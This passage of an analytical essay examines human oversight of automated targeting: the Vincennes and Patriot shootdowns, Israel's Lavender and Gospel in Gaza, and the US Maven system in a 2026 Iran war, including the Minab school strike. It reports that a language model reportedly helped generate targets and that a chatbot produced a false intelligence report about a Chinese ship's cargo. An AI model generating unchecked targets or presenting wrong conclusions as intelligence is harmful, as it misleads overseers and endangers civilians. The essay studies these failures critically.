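Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the adviser's false final report of a rapid dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this unlikely, because the aircraft had not answered any warnings and a hostile one could still have attacked from 13,000 feet and nine miles away. The tapes cannot show what Rogers would have done with correct information.

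Engineers also could not extract data from the Aegis display system, so the inquiry could not determine which buttons Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer had pressed at the most important consoles. The finding that the adviser did not check the altitude therefore seems to rest on testimony, which the tapes had shown to be unreliable on other points.

Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the defence secretary agreed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators, not Aegis. That division is too simple, because Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and to help the captain separate crucial information from the rest.

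Fogarty was on the staff of Crist, who had appointed him. He had asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage but did not have either. He held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a battle. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, the Iranian government maintains that American forces had repeatedly provoked the Iranians and then shot down the aircraft recklessly, in violation of international law. The airliner's recorded altitude does little to resolve that dispute.

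### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot software classified missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft but received no reply, because its transponder had a fault that the pilot and navigator did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode, although the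 most likely fault, a power failure, might have stopped the Tornado from replying in that mode too.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched the missile themselves. The British investigators described the battery as operating "autonomously", and FlightGlobal (2004) wrote of an "autonomous mode". The term meant that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

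Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice recognising the specific Iraqi threats or false alarms. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the object had been a missile, and the crew had little other information about the airspace around them.

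*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British board took a broader view and listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves. The two findings are compatible, because a crew can follow every rule and still contribute little to the decision to fire if the rules allow them to act on a mistaken symbol.

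On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which made the same mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries misidentified the jet and soldiers violated launch procedures, but that the military's public summary explained neither failure. If both batteries relied on similar software, their agreement was weak evidence that the identification was correct.

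The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootings and found that the F/A-18 had been falsely classified as a ballistic missile. It called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said that operators were trained to trust the software. For the F/A-18 shooting, its public summary does not give the decision time, that crew's training or the firing mode, so it is unclear from the summary whether soldiers ordered the launch or failed to stop an automatic one. The Board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

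Sharkey attributes both shootings to operators having to veto an attack quickly. That explanation does not fit the Tornado shooting, in which soldiers launched the missile themselves. It may fit the F/A-18 shooting, although the violation of launch procedures suggests that soldiers took some active part.

The Board's figures show why trusting the software was a poor rule for this war. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have classified 99.98 per cent of the sorties correctly but still produced about nine false missiles. An operator who trusted every missile symbol would then have been wrong about half the time. False alarms did occur. In another account in the AI Incident Database, a reporter with one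 battery described operators seeing spurious targets labelled as ballistic missiles.

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. In December 2004 the US Army (2004) described its own improvements, including satellite radio to give battalions a better picture of the airspace.

### Opposite errors

On the Vincennes, Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported what the plane was doing. In Kuwait, the Patriot software misclassified the Tornado, and the crew acted on the mistake. An armed force that studied only the Vincennes might tell its crews to trust the computer, as Patriot crews had already learned to do, while one that studied only the Kuwait shooting might tell them to trust their own judgement, which had failed on the Vincennes.

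Both people and machines contributed to each failure. The equipment on the Vincennes let an operator select one aircraft while querying the area around another. The Patriot misclassified its target because of criteria that people had chosen before the war, and the British investigators thought those criteria should have been narrower to match the known Iraqi threat. Investigators would have missed both problems if they had examined only the actions of the last person to press a button.

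### Inquiries into newer systems

Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shooting to many problems, some of them systemic. AI-based decision support would make some inquiries harder. The British investigators could criticise the Patriot's criteria because programmers had written them down. A machine-learning model may have no written criteria, so investigators would need the exact version of the model and its inputs to rerun the case. If the system was an agent of the kind Davidovic describes, the rerun might produce a different output.

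Investigators may also lack a measurement as reliable as altitude. Radar data showed that flight 655 was climbing, but no sensor can directly measure whether a man belongs to an armed group. Newer software could at least log what each user opened and saw, which the Vincennes tapes did not record.

The number of decisions is another obstacle. Fogarty's investigation focused on seven minutes aboard one ship. He had a team of seven, with help from outside engineers and medical staff, and finished his report 25 days after the shooting. No armed force could investigate each of several hundred strikes a day so thoroughly.

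Somebody also has to suspect a mistake before an inquiry begins. The crew of the Vincennes first reported that they had shot down an F-14, and they repeated this more than nine hours later. By then, headquarters knew that flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. If software wrongly links a man to an armed group and a strike kills him, there may be no evidence of the error as obvious as an overdue airliner, and the official record may continue to list him as a fighter.

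## Soldiers' accounts of Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is harder to examine than the Vincennes case, in which Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories against data tapes. Much of the evidence about Gaza comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli military denies a large part of what they say. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

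The best-known claims come from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

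### What Gospel and Lavender were reported to do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other fixed objects as possible targets, while Lavender suggests people. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, says both help combine intelligence into target profiles.

Israel wanted such tools partly because its air force had run out of useful targets in earlier wars. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts whose job was to build a bank of targets before a war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day in 2021. A Washington Post investigation published in late 2024 reports that Gospel's image recognition could find tiny changes in years of satellite pictures, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher. A former military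 leader told the newspaper that this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

According to +972's sources, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learns which features known members share and looks for them in everyone else. The Post's sources gave examples, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address and phone number. People set the rating at which someone becomes a suspect.

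Four of +972 Magazine's six sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative.

This was the number of people marked, not the number attacked. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets of all kinds by mid-December 2023. They had therefore probably not yet attacked many of the people on the longest list.

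### Where people entered the process

The Post's sources said the targeting process was slow before the war. Analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

According to +972's sources, the army decided after 7 October to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone.

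The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women. B. said a voice was enough to tell. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

Other people and programs handled the next steps. An officer entered the man's name into tracking software such as Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when he came home, and a targeting officer marked the house for bombing. B. said that permission to bomb also required an examination of the expected civilian harm. One source said he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

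The account of Gospel is less specific. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person would go over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source said that staff worked from a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The 20-second figure applies to Lavender's junior suspects, not to Gospel or to senior commanders.

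### Corroboration by other outlets

The Guardian also published the Lavender claims in April 2024, but it used the same officers' accounts, which +972 had shared with it (Fortune, 2024). The two publications are therefore not independent sources for the claims.

The Post offers better corroboration because it interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, although some of its anonymous sources may also have spoken to +972. Two people said that at the start of the war the military began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to validate a Lavender prediction. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which closely matches B.'s account.

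However, the Post also reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Even the shortest of these reviews is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Practice evidently varied between units, periods or kinds of target, so B.'s figure is not a reliable average for the whole campaign.

According to +972's sources, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war. The Post reported that the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing numerous testimonies from soldiers, gave a figure of about 15. The New York Times reported 20.

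The timing is less certain. One of +972's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Yet the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks later. The officers may have served in different places or remembered the dates differently. Their accounts are much stronger evidence that very light review occurred than of how long it lasted or how many people died because of it.

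### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims. It told +972 that the systems were "auxiliary tools", that an analyst had to examine each target independently, and that officers assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the IDF denied using AI to designate people as targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a reply in which the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. UPI (2024) reports that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended its use a few days later.

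The IDF (2024) gave a fuller account in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF says that, under a standing procedure that binds all its intelligence officers, only a trained and authorised analyst may identify a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Gospel suggests objects that may have a military connection. The analyst must then examine the basis of the suggestion and any other relevant information, and may not rely on the suggestion alone.

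The IDF says that Lavender organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that staff regularly update and verify the data. It denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces may attack, and says that being included is not enough to make someone a target.

An operational commander, not the officers who identify a target, decides whether to strike it after considering intelligence, legal, humanitarian and other advice. The procedures also require feasible precautions and a separate proportionality assessment for every strike, whatever the category of target. The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. It told the Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

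If officers followed these rules, the human role was substantial. The soldiers, however, describe what they say happened during particular weeks, and their accounts and the IDF's could both be accurate if units broke the rules or commanders relaxed them for a time. The IDF's account contains no figures for review times, rejected nominations or errors, which would help to show whether practice followed the rules.

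Some earlier Israeli statements also fit poorly with the description of Lavender as merely a database. In a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, the head of a military data science centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The lecture therefore supports +972's account of how such software worked, but also the IDF's position that people were supposed to make the decisions.

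In 2023 the IDF said that Gospel gave analysts recommendations, with the goal of a "complete match" between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification (Defense Mirror, *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, 2023). Such a match would be reassuring only if the analysts reached their own view before seeing the recommendation.

### What a 20-second check could find

B.'s check could catch one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a fighter. Suppose Lavender marked 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten were women. The check would remove the two women and leave eight wrongly marked men among the remaining 98. It could not catch what B. called the most common error, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

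A 20-second review at this step might be enough if someone had already spent several hours examining the man. The IDF says that analysts had already gathered, assessed and categorised the intelligence in these tools. But the officers said the army had checked a sample of the list and then stopped requiring anyone to examine the rest.

The short review also does not show what happened later. According to the officers, others still had to locate the man, estimate the civilian harm and choose a weapon. But these steps are separate from checking whether he is a fighter. Someone who counts the people in a house assumes that one of them is a fighter, and may count correctly without noticing that he is a civil defence worker.

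Senior commanders may also have lacked the information to question an identification. According to the Post, analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. The Post also reports that an internal audit found that some Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. Commanders who did not know that a finding came from software would have had no particular reason to ask about such faults.

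Some of the haste seems to have been a choice. If B. checked 60 people a day at 20 seconds each, the checks took him 20 minutes a day. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days. Half an hour on each of 37,000 people would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 62 hours per soldier. In practice, the checks would have taken considerably longer, because not all of these soldiers were analysts and they also had to handle Gospel's nominations. Even so, the figures suggest that the centre could have given each person more than 20 seconds.

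One source defended the short checks, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. That argument is hard to accept when the target is a man asleep at home, since +972's sources said most of the homes they bombed were not in military use. B. attributed the hurry to superiors who shouted for more targets.

### The 10 per cent error rate

The 10 per cent error rate comes from the sample that reportedly led the army to rely on Lavender. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 14 per cent. Sample size is therefore a fairly minor problem, and the definition of an error matters more.

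+972 Magazine first describes the 90 per cent as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and later treats the other 10 per cent as people who were not in its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted a policeman as a correct result because he worked for the Hamas government, well over 10 per cent of the people identified could have been unlawful to attack. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

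It is also unclear how the checkers decided whether an identification was correct. If they consulted the same phone records as the software, they might have confirmed its mistakes. A check of names could also miss the errors B. described, because Lavender may have correctly identified a phone's owner when another man was carrying the phone.

The error rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and lowering it adds 17,000 weaker matches, 30 per cent of them wrong. The list then has 37,000 names, of which 7,100, or 19 per cent, are wrong, even though the earlier sample was accurate when the staff checked it.

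A rough comparison suggests that something like this may have happened. A list of 37,000 people that was 90 per cent correct would contain 33,300 real operatives. +972's 2023 investigation reported that Israel estimated there were about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Lavender would have had to identify all of them, plus 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad. Either the estimate was too low, the definition of an operative had become broader, or the longest list was less accurate than the sample.

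Critics sometimes present the numbers as more certain than they are. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes 37,000 as a minimum, but B. called it a peak. The analysis also infers that the military may have misidentified thousands of civilians. This is a reasonable inference about how many people were wrongly marked, since 10 per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but nobody can calculate from that figure how many people were killed by mistake.

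Klonowska's question about what to compare a system's accuracy with applies here too. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but +972 gives no error rate for people doing the same work in the same weeks. The most useful measurement would have been the error rate of the system and an analyst working together. Grief does not affect the system, and an analyst with enough time could check whether a phone had been borrowed, so together they might have made fewer mistakes than either alone.

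### Choices that reviewers could not correct

According to +972's sources, commanders decided to attack junior members, to bomb them at home with their families, usually at night, and to use unguided bombs on them because precise ones were expensive. Many of the deaths the officers described would therefore have happened even if analysts had identified every man correctly.

Suppose the military bombs 100 houses, each containing one man whom Lavender marked and ten civilians. Everyone inside dies, and ten of the marked men are not fighters, so the strikes kill 1,010 civilians. If reviewers had correctly identified every marked man, they would have cancelled ten strikes and saved 110 civilians. The other 900 would still have died, because the rules allowed those strikes. A limit of five civilians per strike would have prevented all 100 strikes.

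B., one of the officers, said that when the limit on civilian deaths dropped from 15 to five, his unit found it very hard to attack because it could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The limit later rose again. The reported limits were far higher for senior commanders, and one source said that the army authorised killing about 300 civilians in an attack on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

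Software still contributed to the consequences of these decisions. A policy of attacking every junior member at home would have been hard to carry out if analysts had needed days to find each one. The Post reports that some people familiar with the IDF's practices think automation made the higher civilian limits possible. Better review might therefore have reduced the number of attacks by slowing the process, even where it found no errors.

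The estimates of civilian harm raise a separate question about quality. The Post's sources said the military estimated how many people were in an area from drone footage and phones connecting to cell towers. +972 Magazine reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in homes, and that officers sometimes bombed a house without confirming that the target was inside. An investigator should record such failures separately from the limit on civilian deaths. If the limit is 15 and a poor estimate shows 12 people when 30 are present, the review has failed, but if the estimate correctly shows 15, the deaths follow from the commander's choice.

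### Legal readings

Lawyers disagree partly because they start from different facts. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024) argues that much of the criticism of Gospel rests on misunderstandings of how armed forces work and what AI tools can do. It usefully warns against treating a nomination as an order to fire, but it predates the officers' claims about Lavender. RUSI's analyst had also seen Gospel's role as limited, but later wrote that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions and that Israel's use of AI seemed more about speed than accuracy.

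Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violating the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters. In its release, *Gaza*, it acknowledged that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far the military combined them with other intelligence. Those facts matter a great deal to the legal case, because an inquiry can lawfully start from a weak prediction and go on to find better evidence.

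If the officers' account is accurate, the most serious problem with identification concerns the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. One source said that even if you did not know the machine was right about a person, you knew that "statistically it's fine". But a list's average accuracy does not satisfy that duty for a man on it if a few minutes checking the raw intelligence would have shown that he had inherited a fighter's phone.

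A fixed limit on civilian deaths can serve as a safeguard if it determines who must approve a strike. An American general told an interviewer in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command. +972's sources said that Israeli officers applied their limits to all suspected junior militants without weighing each case. This would conflict with the IDF's procedures and the proportionality rule, under which a commander may not accept 15 deaths merely because the limit is 15.

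A court would need evidence about particular strikes to decide between these accounts. The Post reports that South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question whether software made crucial decisions about bombing targets. Records of what each analyst opened, which version of the procedure applied that day and what the commander knew about the people in the house would help answer it. They would also show whether a death was mainly the responsibility of the person who reviewed the name or of those who set the review rules.

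## The Maven system and the 2026 war with Iran

American officials have said publicly that software helped them choose targets in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The software was the Maven Smart System, which the XVIII Airborne Corps had tried out in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. On the first day of the war, American missiles destroyed a school in the town of Minab. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

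### From drone footage to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. The first algorithms searched the footage for vehicles, people and buildings. Google worked on the project, but after its staff protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir later built the much broader Maven Smart System.

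The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old and concern image recognition. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer versions may do much better. Even perfect image recognition would not have been enough in a case like Minab, because software can correctly recognise a two-storey building while its users are wrong about who is inside.

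The system now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Commanders use it both for targeting and for directing their forces. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, completing hours or days of work in minutes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven therefore recommends actions as well as describing the situation.

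Maven also draws on large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of what Claude did in the war differ widely. Semafor writes only that Maven takes in bits of data from such models. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, states that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. The technology site The Decoder, citing earlier reports, credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

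That number is very close to the number of targets American forces hit that day. If both figures are right, and the forces hit mostly what the model suggested, human reviewers rejected very few of its suggestions. But somebody may have reported the total number of strikes as the number of targets the model suggested. Without a log of the model's suggestions, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

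### The first day of Operation Epic Fury

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. Officials involved in the Minab investigation told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to finalise targets.

The War on the Rocks article divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This figure assumes that one team decided on all the targets, one after another, within those 24 hours. But a headquarters can prepare its list in advance and have several teams review it in parallel. For example, twenty teams working round the clock for the three days before the attack could have spent about 86 minutes on each target. The Pentagon has not published how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked or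 how many nominations they rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate the real average.

Under American doctrine, a target is handled by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match them with weapons), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. This comparison covers the preparation of the list, not the time a lawyer or commander then spent on each target.

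Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which carried out the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. He also insisted that humans approved the targets, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. That is probably true, since none of these accounts suggests that software launched a weapon by itself. His statement establishes a minimum extent of human involvement, but not what the people who approved a target knew about it.

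### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on Saturday 28 February. Reported death tolls vary. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* puts the total at 175.

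The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base together, and that images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The American target database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026, so its description was about ten years out of date. Outsiders do not know when anyone last reviewed the entry.

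Reporters learned the preliminary findings of the American investigation by 11 March. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated data might be to blame, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. The Defense Intelligence Agency referred questions to the Pentagon, according to CNN's account in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

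These outlets had their own sources, but many of those sources were describing the same preliminary review. Their agreement is good evidence of what the reviewers found, but it doesn't separately confirm that the reviewers were right. The satellite images independently support the central point, that the site had changed long before the strike.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, the Los Angeles Times and The Decoder report. But the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the main database from which the military develops targets, so for almost seven years the people working on the target were unlikely to see the warning.

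Semafor's report argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. If each comparison took ten minutes, 14 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in one twelve-hour shift, provided they had clear recent images of every site. A new wall would not have proved that there was a school, but a new wall and a separate entrance would have given them a reason to find out what the building was, and Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information showed that it was a school.

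### What is known about the role of AI

No published evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target. The site was already misclassified in the database when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it was later among those recommended for the first day. Maven was in general use during the campaign, but outsiders do not know whether an algorithm ranked the site, a language model summarised its file or a targeteer kept it on the list.

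Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If the account is right, it is an example of automation bias. The staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand the tools in a way that differs from the contract.

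After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check the staff had counted on was technically possible. Its absence does not make the earlier version defective, because there is no public sign that the Pentagon had asked for such a check. Palantir may have fully met its contract while some users believed the software did more than it did. An assessor should therefore ask users what they think a system checks and compare their answers with what it does check.

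In July, CNN's sources described a different failure. According to The New Arab's summary, three of them said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". Harici, a Turkish news site citing the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve each addition to a strike list. Two sources said that senior commanders' decision to ignore the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

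In CNN's account, people ignored a machine's warnings, whereas in Bloomberg's, they trusted a machine to warn them and it did not. Both accounts could be true. A senior officer may have overridden the alerts in the target-development platform, and someone working in Maven may later have seen the site without a warning and assumed that it was current. This is only a possibility, because neither account establishes whether alerts carried over from one system to the other. An investigator could check whether Maven displayed the alert or any record that an officer had overridden it.

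Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI, but as with the Vincennes, that division is too simple. People kept the outdated entry and apparently bypassed the alerts, while other people decided which databases to connect and what the software would check. Even if AI had no part in the original error, it may have made a reviewer less likely to find it.

### The missing civilian-harm review

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut their staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Officials said no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning.

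Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The Biden administration had expanded the work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether non-combatants are present and suggest strikes with lower risk.

The Los Angeles Times notes that it is unclear whether these checks would have raised doubts about Minab. A specialist who mapped the surroundings would have had a good chance of noticing a playground beside a military base. But Central Command's one remaining specialist could not have reviewed the whole list in time, because 1,000 reviews at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or more than twelve 40-hour weeks. The cuts reduced both the extent of human involvement and its quality, because the remaining reviewers had other jobs and different training.

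### Findings on legal responsibility

Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In *Iran* (2026), it called for reform and accountability in the American military.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission classed both this strike and another in the town of Lamerd, which killed 22 people, as indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

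The two accounts of the alerts matter for judging whether conduct went "beyond negligence". An officer who knew the intelligence was old, saw an instruction to verify it and chose to continue took a conscious risk. A targeteer who wrongly believed that Maven had checked the date may only have been careless. The same strike could involve both people, so a court would have to consider separately what each knew.

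Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, although weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had fired the missiles.

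### The congressional hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing also worried about the speed of AI military targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Minab supports the first concern more clearly than the second. If the reported approval process applied, at least one senior officer approved the site for the strike list, and this did not prevent the strike on the school. Haste evidently contributed, since officials said it led people to bypass checks. But the database had been wrong for years, and a commander with more time and the same file might have approved the same target. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at a new image or search for the analyst's note.

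The Pentagon maintains that people remain in charge. Its official said this about the revised targeting doctrine, and Cooper said it about the war with Iran. Neither was responding to the hearing, and their statements are compatible with the witnesses' argument that approval may not be enough. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing how often reviewers reject nominations and how often those rejections turn out to be justified.

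The War on the Rocks article accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while working at the speed these systems allow. It proposes redesigning oversight, partly by using AI to challenge proposed targets, and warns that the software may already have determined which options a commander sees. It also points out that review involves more than checking facts and law. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. For example, a lawful strike on an enemy commander might wreck secret ceasefire talks he is taking part in. If reviewers have time only to confirm the commander's identity, they might not raise that objection.

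### The Chinese ship

CNN, relying on four anonymous sources, reported on 18 September that AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Other outlets, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated CNN's account and so do not confirm it independently.

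According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a special operations analyst used a chatbot in the spring, during the war, to examine intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this result into a standard intelligence report. The officials who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence.

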